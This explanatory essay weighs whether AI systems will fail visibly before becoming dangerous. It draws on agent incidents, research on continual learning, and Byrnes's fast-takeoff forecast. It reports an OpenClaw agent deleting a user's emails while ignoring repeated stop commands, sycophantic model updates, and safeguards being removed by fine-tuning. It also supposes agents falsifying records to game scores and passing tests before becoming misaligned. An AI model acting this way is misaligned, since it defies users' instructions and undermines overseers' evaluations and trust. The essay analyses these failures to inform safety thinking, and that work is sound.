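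Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), relaying the *New York Times*, described later mistakes, including rota errors that closed the shop for several days and an order of 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff, which Luna put on sale instead. Early losses were about $13,000, according to Bloomberg figures in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder before it acted.

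This is close to the pattern Herd predicted from the Peter Principle. After the agents got better at running a fridge, their developers moved them on to a shop with staff and a lease, where they again failed visibly and their failures cost more.

### The deleted email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it for weeks to sort a small test inbox, and it worked well enough that she came to trust it. In February 2026 she tried it on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to.

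The agent started clearing out the inbox without asking. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again at 6:03, this time using its name and capital letters. The agent kept running commands. A note on one of them described trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to her computer and shut down the processes by hand. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's report that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

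Yue blamed the agent's memory. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. She believed that her large inbox had triggered compaction and that the summary had left out her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, gives her explanation and adds that the agent may have gone back to what it had done in the test inbox.

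This is the most likely explanation, but the agent's later account conflicts with it. When Yue asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. If that was true, the agent had kept the instruction and disregarded it, which would be closer to misalignment than to forgetfulness. But the reply is weak evidence either way, because her question restated the instruction, and the agent could have agreed with her even if the summary had lost it entirely.

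Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent ignored commands that Yue had sent only a minute earlier, which looks like a separate fault in how it handled interruptions. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that OpenClaw had a built-in command, the plain message "stop". Yue's messages all contained other words.

OpenClaw (2026) almost immediately expanded its list of stop phrases, in version 2026.2.24. Openclaw Newsletter announced the change in the same issue as the story of Yue's inbox. The new list included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which would have matched two of her messages. The agent had meanwhile saved a rule that it must show her a plan and get approval before acting. It saved the rule to its memory file, which survives compaction.

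Yue's posts went viral, and most people blamed her. She herself called it a rookie mistake. Readers on Slashdot said she should have made a backup, tested on a copy or never given such a program access to her email. One objected to the phrase "go rogue" and said that OpenClaw was just badly written software. Others suspected a publicity stunt. These readers are not a representative sample of the public, but most of them saw a broken tool and a careless owner, which fits poorly with Herd's expectation that people will respond to an agent's mistakes as they would to a strange creature.

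Bing's chatbot had the opposite problem with memory in February 2023, because its web searches could return the many accounts of its odd behaviour that soon appeared online. Gwern argued that these accounts gave the chatbot's persona a memory outside the model, which later models could also pick up by training on web data.

### What the failures imply about a fast learner

These cases are good evidence that companies release limited systems that then fail publicly, but they do not show that a system able to learn quickly would also fail publicly at first. Byrnes could accept every incident above without changing his mind, because he expects the decisive system to be a different kind of AI, and his argument does not require a language model to run a shop well. Both men would expect these failures, so the failures do little to show which of them is right.

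None of the four systems went from learning badly to learning well. Tay learned but did not improve. OpenAI replaced its update with an older version. Claudius did better mainly because people replaced its model and reorganised its work. The six months between the two reports therefore measure how fast Anthropic and Andon Labs worked, and are little evidence of how fast an AI could learn a trade by practising it.

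The incidents bear on only part of Herd's forecast. The public will see a clumsy learner if the clumsy stage lasts for a while and if the developer releases the system during that stage. In symbols,

$$P(\text{seen}) = P(\text{slow}) \times P(\text{released} \mid \text{slow}).$$

Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance of a slow stage and a 60% chance of release during it, which makes 18% overall. That person might raise the chance of release to 90% after considering the incidents, because Microsoft put a learning chatbot on Twitter with little idea of what would happen and firms have been releasing unfinished agents since. The total would then be 27%. The incidents don't change the estimated chance of a slow stage, which is what most of the disagreement between Herd and Byrnes is about.

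A learner could also make just as many mistakes as its predecessors but in far less time, or out of public view. An agent might have to serve 500 customers, for example, before it became a competent shopkeeper. In one shop with 20 customers a day, it would be visibly bad at the job for 25 days. If 100 copies worked in 100 such shops and pooled what they learned, they would be competent a quarter of the way through the first day, though real trades may not permit such pooling. If the developer used simulated customers, the public might see no mistakes at all, though simulations often leave out what makes real customers difficult, just as Yue's test inbox did not match the size of the real one.

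### Failures that become known

Any list of incidents also omits many failures. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, invites people to submit reports. Its material on Tay includes Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). A failure gets into such a record only if people notice it, publish an account of it and submit that account.

Some kinds of failure are much more likely to reach the press than others. Suppose that agents wrongly delete 1,000 people's files and give another 1,000 people flattering but bad advice. If the press reports 1 in 20 of the deletions and 1 in 1,000 of the cases of bad advice, the public record will contain 50 deletions and one case of bad advice, although the two were equally common.

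Yue's story drew attention because her job was to make AI behave. Other OpenClaw users had the same trouble with less publicity. The Daily Star mentions users who reported losing days of an agent's memory to compaction, and VelvetShark's guide to the program, *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, claims that every user runs into the problem. Project Vend is unusual for different reasons: Anthropic's staff were trying to make Claudius misbehave, and the company chose to publish the results. This approach is useful for finding faults but gives little evidence of how often they would cause problems in an ordinary shop.

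The list includes only failures that became public. This selection partly supports Herd's argument, because it implies that limited systems fail much more often than the headlines suggest. But it also means that the list cannot show that dangerous systems fail visibly first. The list would omit a system that became competent in a laboratory without a stage of embarrassing failures, as well as one whose owner kept its failures quiet, so the absence of such systems from the list is not evidence that they are impossible.

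### Quick repairs

Each of these failures prompted a quick response, which can remove the symptom without fixing the cause. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reported that Microsoft's engineers stopped Tay from making racist and sexist remarks. But blocking some topics had not made the chatbot better at choosing what to say. On 30 March 2016, a week after its launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it started posting about drugs.

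OpenClaw's new stop phrases have the same weakness. They make an agent easier to interrupt, but they don't keep compaction from leaving an instruction out of its summary. The rule that Yue's agent saved protects only one instruction. If she later told the agent in chat never to email a particular colleague, compaction could lose that instruction too.

OpenAI's repair went further, because it added tests and changed the rules for launching a model. The underlying problem remains, because people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so any developer that trains on their approval will tend to make its models too agreeable. Similarly, Anthropic suspected that many of Claudius's later errors came from training Claude to be helpful, which had made it act like a friend who wants to be nice when the shop needed someone who could say no. The shop's new procedures stopped most of the losses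 but did not prevent the mistake over the onion contract.

Fast repairs can also make people less likely to treat a failure as a warning. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, which often follow a series of near misses. After each near miss nothing terrible happens, so people conclude that the danger was exaggerated and carry on. The GPT-4o episode was over in five days, and OpenClaw had new stop phrases within about two days. In terms of usable time, a patch may lengthen $r$, the time people need to recognise the warning, because it removes the evidence before they have understood it.

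The weaknesses behind these failures have lasted much longer than the failures themselves. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claudius had gone back on its own decision about discounts within days. A report in August 2026, 14 months and several generations of Claude later, said that Luna had to be reminded of a policy it had written itself. This gives some support to Herd's forecast, which requires weak memory to persist while companies put agents to wider use. But one developer's experimental shops are thin evidence for how long it will persist.

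## How language models learn after release, and what would end the limits

How long agents stay forgetful depends on which ways of learning developers can make work. After release, a model can learn from the text in its context, from a database that a program searches for it, from notes it writes for itself, or through changes to its weights. Developers use the first three widely. Changing the weights is still mostly research, though it most resembles how a person gets better at a job.

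### One mistake, remembered four ways

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to book deliveries. The agent sends a lorry to a primary school at 8:30 a.m., when lorries may not use the road because children are arriving. The driver turns back, and the dispatcher tells the agent what went wrong.

The dispatcher's message becomes part of the context, which is all the text the model processes each time it writes. The model processes the correction again at every step, so it can avoid early deliveries to schools for the rest of the session without any change to its weights. The next morning, a new session starts with an empty context, and the agent may book an 8:30 delivery again.

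A program can carry the correction over by saving old messages in a database, comparing each new request with them, and copying the closest matches into the context before the model answers. When the school next orders, the program should find the dispatcher's message. But if the order gives only a street address, the search may miss the message, and the agent will repeat the mistake.

The agent could also write its own note in a file loaded at the start of every session: "Ask when the site can take a lorry. Schools: after 9:15 only." Or it might save a skill, which is a set of instructions for a recurring task, sometimes with a short program. With a skill for this job, the agent might look up the council's road restrictions before each booking. A note can be more general than the original correction, but the agent may generalise badly. If it writes "no morning deliveries to schools", it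 will refuse a school that wants a bread delivery at ten.

A training program uses this episode and many others to adjust the weights so that good bookings become more likely. If this works, the agent will ask about access before it sends a lorry to a hospital or a street market, without a note to remind it. But nobody can inspect the weights and find the school episode in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

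| Route | What lasts | What can go missing | Can people read it? | Can copies share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | The exact words, for one session | Everything, when the session ends | Yes | Only if someone pastes it in |
| Search of a store | The exact words | Whatever the search fails to find | Yes | Yes, if they use the same store |
| Notes and skills | The agent's own version of the lesson | Details the agent left out or got wrong | Yes | Yes, by copying the file |
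| Changes to the weights | A changed tendency | The details of the event, and sometimes other skills | Not reliably | Yes, if they run on the new weights |

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort these routes into three levels by what changes. Level one is learning in the context. Level two is learning through a store, which includes searched databases and the agent's own notes. Level three is learning that changes the system's parameters, meaning the weights or the way the agent's parts fit together. A system can use several levels at once. New versions that a developer trains and releases do not count as continual learning in this sense, so OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT was not an example of it.

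They also give a compact way to write the difference between a fixed system and one that learns. Let $x$ be a request and $z_{s,t}$ the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its memories and weights. The system draws its answer from the distribution

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x).$$

In a completely frozen system, $z$ never changes, so the first customer and the millionth could get the same range of answers to the same request. At any of the three levels, $z$ changes, and the answer to $x$ may depend on what the system learned from earlier customers or messages.

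### Whether notes could be enough

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that agents which rely on notes will ever do whole jobs as well as people. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom plays for one session and leaves notes for the next. No student will play well at the first attempt, however long the line, because the experience has to accumulate in somebody's brain.

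In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a January 2026 essay, Samuel Knoche considers a reply to this kind of argument. Large contexts, good search and stronger models may be enough for any practical purpose, just as powerful engines and fixed wings let aeroplanes fly without flapping like birds. Knoche is sceptical because he suspects that a model learning from its context mostly recombines ideas it already has, whereas training could form new ones.

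Each argument fits some kinds of work. The rule about school deliveries takes one sentence to write down, but a good dispatcher's sense of which customers will tolerate a late lorry is harder to put in a file. An agent without that sense would be the useful but limited system Herd has in mind. How long such systems last depends heavily on how much office work is, like the saxophone, hard to learn from written instructions, and nobody has measured that.

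### Why new training damages old skills

Developers could in principle train a model every night on what its copies did that day. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason today's language models stay largely fixed.

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. For example, a model might have a single weight $w$, with an error of $(w-2)^2$ on deliveries and $(w-6)^2$ on invoices. Training on deliveries moves $w$ to 2, where the delivery error is zero. Training on invoices alone then moves $w$ to 6, and the delivery error rises to 16. Training doesn't correct this increase because the new data contains no deliveries.

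One remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the old value, so that training minimises

$$(w-6)^2 + \lambda (w-2)^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$w = \frac{6+2\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $w$ settles at 4 and the error is 4 on both tasks. With $\lambda = 3$, $w$ settles at 3, which cuts the delivery error to 1 but raises the invoice error to 9. The penalty protects the old skill by making the new one harder to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists two other kinds of remedy: mixing old examples in with the new ones, and adding new weights for the new task while leaving the old weights unchanged. It also notes that standard methods usually assume somebody marks where one task ends and the next begins. A wholesaler's agent would not be told that its task had changed when the Christmas rush started.

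Language models may retain much of what they appear to forget. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the birthdays, universities and employers of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 training steps.

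Zheng and colleagues checked whether the damaged model had lost the facts by briefly retraining it on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the second half. The damaged model scored nearly 100% early in the retraining and 96% at the end, so it still had the knowledge but had stopped using it to answer that type of question.

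This should help anyone trying to build a continual learner, because a lost habit is easier to restore than lost knowledge. But without access to old data, even the best remedy tested, freezing the layers nearest the input, raised accuracy on the old task only from 11% to 44%. The other methods got no higher than 22%. A wholesaler would not keep an agent whose accuracy on its existing work fell to 44% whenever it learned something new.

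### Turning a day's work into a lesson

Even if language models stopped forgetting what they had already learned, they would still need feedback to learn from. Maths exercises come with answers, but most work does not, and its results are often late or misleading, if they arrive at all.

Suppose the delivery agent makes 1,000 bookings and customers complain about 50. Heavy traffic caused 20 of those complaints, and the agent's mistakes caused the other 30. Another 100 bookings were bad, but drivers coped and nobody complained. If the training program treats a complaint as failure and no complaint as success, it rewards 100 of the 130 bad bookings, or 77%, and punishes 20 good ones. More bookings would not help, because the program would mislabel them in the same proportions.

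Even with correct labels, a program would still have to work out which step to change. A booking that fails after 40 steps may have failed because of a single early assumption, in which case discouraging all 40 steps would discourage 39 sound ones. The program would also have to judge whether the lesson applies to this school, all schools, or every site with restricted access. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey about robots, finds that as experience accumulates, the central difficulty shifts from collecting more data to working out which experiences are worth learning from.

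One commenter on Knoche's essay thought data was the biggest bottleneck, because models train on books and documents that rarely show somebody failing, getting feedback and improving. Models therefore get little practice at learning. Herd replied that suitable data could come from the agents' own sessions, together with evaluations of what was worth remembering. The commenter's point still seems to hold, since someone or something has to make those evaluations well.

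### What researchers have got into the weights

Researchers have had the most success teaching models facts. A group at Georgia Tech wrote 41 scenarios of invented events between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could already know the answers. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to turn these events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trains another model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 63.32% after using one of the best rival methods. For Google's Gemma 3, the figures were 79.07% and 53.73%.

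Synapse did especially well on questions that required connecting several events. It was worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching a database still worked better for those. The experiment used a controlled world in which every question had a known right answer, and the group has not tried using Synapse to keep up with real news.

In November 2025, Google researchers published Hope, a design meant to help models retain what they learn. Some parts of the model update quickly and others slowly, so that new material can pass from the fast parts to the slow ones. Knoche describes a test in which a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned only from its context lost the first language once it was given the second. A version that updated at three speeds did nearly as well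 as a model that had studied only one language. For this family of tests, the researchers modified Llama 3 and trained it further. The largest Hope model they built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model has.

A follow-up gives the model a scheduled period offline, which the researchers call sleep. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first moves recent learning into unused weights to avoid overwriting old ones. It then generates practice material that mixes subjects, filters it, and trains on what remains. In a similar test with unfamiliar languages, performance on earlier languages hardly fell. People set the training rules in advance, so the model was not redesigning itself.

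In a third line of work, the model takes part in its own training. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues posted in June 2025, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further in November 2026 and had a model with 27 billion weights edit them directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received graded answers to practice maths problems in each session, drawn from a pool of 3,000. It worked in Python without the usual training software and had at most 20 trial runs to check an edit before submitting it or giving it up.

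The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had never seen. Eight reported sessions produced three submitted edits, with gains of 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 percentage points, and the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

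Two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model by editing 0.016% of its weights, raising its score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The fault was already known, and the model was thousands of times smaller than Astra. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same.

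All of these results come from settings where somebody could check the answers. They are evidence that developers are getting better at storing facts without losing older ones, and weak evidence that models can improve a checkable skill. They provide little evidence about learning from messy work such as the wholesaler's deliveries.

### The case that the limited stage will be short

Knoche argues that today's models have two superhuman memories with no connection between them. Their weights hold more facts and skills than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and their context can hold a 300-page book word for word. A few examples in the context are often enough to teach a model a new notation or style, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends. The rest of the machinery already exists, so progress could come quickly once somebody builds a way to transfer learning from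 context to weights. Engineers call this kind of unused capacity an overhang.

A language model that learned efficiently might be clumsy at a new job for far less time than a human apprentice. A child starting a first job in a warehouse has to learn what a lorry is, how to read an address and why customers dislike waiting. A language model's training already covers all of this, so it would need only the local facts and practice.

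Copies could shorten it further by pooling what they learn, especially about rare events. Suppose one booking in 2,000 involves a road that closes for a street market. An agent that makes 40 bookings a day will encounter this about once in 50 days and may never learn to expect it. A thousand copies together will encounter it about 20 times a day. Patel adds that pooling would reward whoever is ahead, because the best model gets the most demanding work and learns the most from it.

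Knoche supports his view with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He notes that the time horizon had doubled about every 7 months over six years, but every 4 or 5 months from 2024. Many people credit the speedup to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, and he suggests that continual learning could bring a similar change. A speedup of that size would mean that a tenfold rise in the length of tasks took about 15 months instead of 23, which is a serious acceleration but still slow enough for the public to encounter many half-competent learners along the way.

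### The case that learning will arrive gradually

Partial methods have been spreading for some time. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how research has moved from the model itself to the software around it. It reports that simple document search has grown into long-term memory that agents can read and write to, and that libraries of skills built by agents have replaced fixed tools. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has updated its model's weights from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Each of these methods has used up some of Knoche's overhang without a sudden jump. In late 2025, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning soon, but thought that learning at a human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

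Running a separate set of weights for each user is also expensive. A computer runs a model efficiently when it uses the same weights to process thousands of pieces of text at once. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 at once to run efficiently. Someone with a private set of weights couldn't share the machine with other users, so each answer might take over 100 times as much computing power. Knoche likewise expects the first uses to be those where many people share an update, or where a company is rich enough to pay for a model that knows its business.

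These costs would hold back public products more than the developers themselves. An AI company's engineers and agents can easily make full use of one set of weights, so the company could run a frontier continual learner internally long before it could afford to offer one to each customer. Private progress could therefore be fast even if continual learners reach the public slowly, and that combination would most weaken Herd's argument.

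Patel sees a competing pressure to release models early. Anthropic, he writes, used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, such a delay would deprive a developer of four months of learning from customers' work, and a rival with a worse model could catch up by releasing earlier. Models that learn clumsily would then reach the public sooner. This holds only if customers' work teaches a model things that work inside the company cannot. That is very likely true of selling food to schools, but the best place to learn AI research may be inside the company itself.

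Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines, argues that continual learning need not bring general AI any sooner in the years 2026 to 2028. In his account, the first stage of training, on a huge amount of text, gives a model broad but shallow ability. Reinforcement learning then gives it deep ability, but only in narrow skills that developers choose by hand before release. Continual learning might only adapt an agent to a particular job at the shallow level. Such agents would earn more money and displace more workers, which could alarm the public and politicians, but they would not be much more dangerous than before.

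This is close to the interval Herd hopes for. One objector replied that continual learning should greatly increase the length of task agents can handle, which would make them more dangerous. Nesov concedes that his reassurance would fail if an AI could run reinforcement learning on itself and so add deep skills as it needed them. The maths experiment by Fan and colleagues used a different method, but it matters more to Nesov's argument than a better memory would, because it is a small step towards a model that improves its own skills.

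Another commenter doubted that the public would notice the change. He described a university professor who, in February 2024, gave students extra credit for telling ChatGPT that the professor was the leading expert in his field. The professor thought this was teaching the model. People who already believe that chatbots learn from their conversations may not notice when one starts to.

Herd commented under Knoche's essay that nobody knows how good continual learning has to be before it upsets current assumptions about safety and the pace of progress.

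### Tests that go out of date

Continual learning could also weaken the warnings that come from testing. Governments and developers test a model before release on the assumption that customers will use the same model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, warns that many evaluation and alignment methods rely on this assumption.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests by refusing to write malware. After release, its weights change in response to what pleases users. Some users who object to a refusal are security professionals with a good reason for asking, so CodeBot learns, without anyone attacking it, that an objection usually means it should have said yes. If it refused 98% of dangerous requests when tested, and each week's learning cut that rate by a fiftieth of its current level,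 no single week would look alarming, but after six months CodeBot would refuse only 58%.

A few training examples can remove a model's safeguards or restore them, so last month's test result may be a poor guide to its behaviour today, which could be better or much worse. Zheng and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in a standard test and trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity. It then refused none of the requests. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

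Pacchiardi and colleagues think it infeasible to retest systems after every update when they learn often and differently for each user. Copies that are identical at release may come to behave differently. For example, a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy, while a copy in another hospital does not. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers run systems through long simulated histories and try to forecast how their behaviour will change, though they accept that there may be fundamental obstacles to such forecasts.

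The problem can arise without changes to the weights. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that memory settings and instructions can change what a fixed model does from one session to the next. Auditors can at least inspect written memories. If the delivery agent notes that it can improve its punctuality score by marking lorries as arrived before they get there, an auditor can find the note, but if training puts the same trick into the weights, the auditor can look for it only in the agent's behaviour.

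That trick is also an example of how goals might shift. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) compares it to employees becoming less honest about their time when their employers reward billable hours. Developers can choose training material carefully, but they do not choose which behavior is rewarded in a workplace. The post describes two other ways goals might change. An agent with conflicting goals might reason about which should take priority and save its conclusion, and copies that share a memory might then pick up that conclusion from each other. How often any of this would happen is unknown, and the post expresses hope that better training of a model's character would make it rarer.

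For the interval, the worrying possibility is that a system passes its tests while weak and becomes misaligned only once it is competent. It would then never show the clumsy early misbehaviour that should have served as a warning. Drift could also produce warnings. If a weak agent learned to falsify deliveries in public, that would be good evidence of a problem with learning on the job. Investigators would still have to establish whether the fault came from the original training, later experience or both, which would lengthen the recognition time $r$.

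### Signs that the limited stage is ending

A company could announce continual learning tomorrow and mean only a better system of notes. Better recall of long documents would not settle the matter either. More telling evidence would be the following:

- An agent's mistakes at a real job fall month after month although nobody replaces its model or rewrites its instructions. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, never met this condition.
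- It applies a lesson where no note would lead it. After the trouble at the school, it asks about access at a hospital.
- Its gains accumulate. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a second session would have to start from the first session's improved weights and improve them again.
- It keeps its old skills. *Physical AI* recommends measuring retention alongside progress, since an agent can look like a fast learner by sacrificing whatever the test leaves out.
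- It learns from ordinary work, without graded answers.
- What one copy learns improves the others, including copies doing somewhat different work.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next, so it can reuse and refine what it learned earlier. An agent that needed fewer and fewer attempts at later levels, compared with a copy whose memory had been wiped, would be learning from experience. The comparison is needed because a strong model could pass all five levels using knowledge it already had.

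Some signs that the limits were ending would appear in contracts before they appeared in tests. Patel expects that if models come to improve mainly through use, developers will offer discounts to firms that let models train on their work and may withhold the best models from firms that refuse. If developers suddenly became eager to pay for access to ordinary office work, that would suggest they had found a way to learn from it.

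## Steven Byrnes's forecast of a learner that gives no warning

All of these signs depend on somebody using a system while it still learns badly, and Byrnes expects the decisive system to have no users at that stage. In *Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025 and defended in a note added in July 2026, he predicts that a small group with a few chips will build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks the rest of the world will look much as it does now when that happens.

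### Four premises

His argument runs as follows:

1. A fairly simple, general learning algorithm exists, because people have one. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. The design for the whole brain fits in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. That one design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.
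2. Language models lack this algorithm, and no amount of extra training or surrounding software will supply it.
3. A learner built on the algorithm will not get its abilities by imitating human text. It must work out language and everything else for itself, so most of the research will be over before it does anything useful that a language model can't do better.
4. Little then separates useful from superhuman. Whatever lets the learner climb to human understanding will also carry it further, and its developers can make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

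If all four are true, the learner will look like an academic curiosity until shortly before it is superhuman.

Byrnes states the second premise as his belief, without arguing for it in the essay, and expects events to settle it soon. The third premise matters most for warnings. During training, a language model that reads a phrase in some context becomes more likely to write it in that context, which lets the model easily acquire a great deal of human knowledge. A person who hears a baffling remark, by contrast, is more likely to say "huh?" than to repeat it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one together, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical language would ever do so.

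Competition from language models also keeps the learner obscure. A program that could hold a halting conversation about any subject might have made headlines in 2015, but today it would be worse than a free chatbot, and investors and journalists would have little reason to look at it.

### Guesses about speed

Byrnes puts numbers on the last premise but presents them as guesses, with phrases such as "I dunno". He says going from clearly relevant to superhuman might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which by his account puts the same gap at millions of person-years. In calendar time, he guesses 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week.

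The two upper figures are consistent, since 15 people working for two years do 30 person-years of research. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the data-centre chips common when he wrote. He guesses that training from "birth" to adult level would take a couple of weeks, because he assumes the system would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person. At exactly 100 times, 20 years of growing up would take about ten weeks, and finishing in two weeks would require learning about 520 times as fast.

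If people again needed a year to recognise the danger and act on it, the slowest transition he considers likely would leave them a year to spare, but an eight-month transition would end four months before they acted.

Byrnes accepts that developers could choose to go slowly. He thinks this would require one group to be far in the lead, keep excellent secrecy about the algorithm, and be willing to use its lead for careful tests. Even then, he expects this to gain months at best.

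### No customers

Companies sell unreliable language models partly because they need money to build the next ones. Byrnes expects less of this pressure on a group whose experiments run on a few cheap chips. An engineer could spend a month making the system much better instead of preparing the current version for customers. Developers might also delay releasing the system because they were concerned about safety or the system's welfare, or because they wanted to understand it first. He doubts that even the developers would use it much before it became superhuman.

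These reasons are convincing if the transition takes six weeks, but much less so if it takes two years, which is still within his guess. Two years is long enough for a rival to appear and for staff to leave and start companies. Somebody would probably want to sell a system that could learn a trade on the job, and Byrnes allows that an early version might be making money in robotics. The failures in earlier sections suggest that firms do not wait for such products to be reliable. So his forecast of no deployment depends heavily on the transition being near the short end of his range.

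### No need for self-improvement

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on AI doing the research. Byrnes's does not, and he explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving}}.$$

If 20 person-years of work remain, a team of 20 people would finish in a year without help from AI. If two million person-years remain, a company with 2,000 researchers would need a thousand years, so anyone who forecasts that it will finish in one year has to assume that AI does nearly all of the work. Byrnes forecasts fast progress because he thinks little work remains, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts it because it assumes an enormous amount of labour.

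A superhuman learner could do AI research, but Byrnes thinks that an AI brilliant at it would also be brilliant at most other things, so self-improvement would only shorten a transition that was nearly over. On his account, AI-run research would come at the end of the transition, too late to be the first sign of danger.

### What happened in Go

Byrnes supports his third and fourth premises with an analogy to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and that becoming strongly superhuman took very little more. The history of the board game Go allows a rough check of this claim.

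In the table, a head start means stones that the weaker player places on the board before the game. The ratings are rounded from DeepMind's scale, and the dates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are publication dates.

| Date | Program | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Beat a professional with a nine-stone head start | Not on this scale |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beat a professional with a four-stone head start | 1,900 (a later version) |
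| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | 3,100 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 | 3,700 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Beat the March 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training | 5,200 after 40 days |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | About 70 points above its opponent |

The field as a whole spent years at the weak stage. Programs had been playing Go badly since the late 1960s, and more than seven years passed between MoGo's win with a nine-stone handicap and AlphaGo's win over Lee on equal terms.

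Within one training run, the weak stage lasted hours. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* read its progress off DeepMind's graph and put it at about 2,400 after 15 hours, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, and at 4,000 after 40 hours, somewhat above the best. On this kind of scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

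$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

With $d = 1{,}600$, the program at hour 40 should win about 10,000 games against its earlier version for each one it loses. AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after 8 hours, according to DeepMind's first account, or after 30, according to the later journal article. During those hours, thousands of DeepMind's specialised chips generated the practice games, rather than a gaming chip.

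The years of weak programs count as a public warning only if people could tell from those programs what was coming. People could see that computers were improving at Go, but when DeepMind announced AlphaGo, it noted that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Fan Hui's defeat was the best warning that Lee would lose, but DeepMind kept it private until late January 2016, so the public had about six weeks' notice rather than seven years. Nobody outside the company saw the 15 hours in which AlphaGo Zero was weaker than a strong professional.

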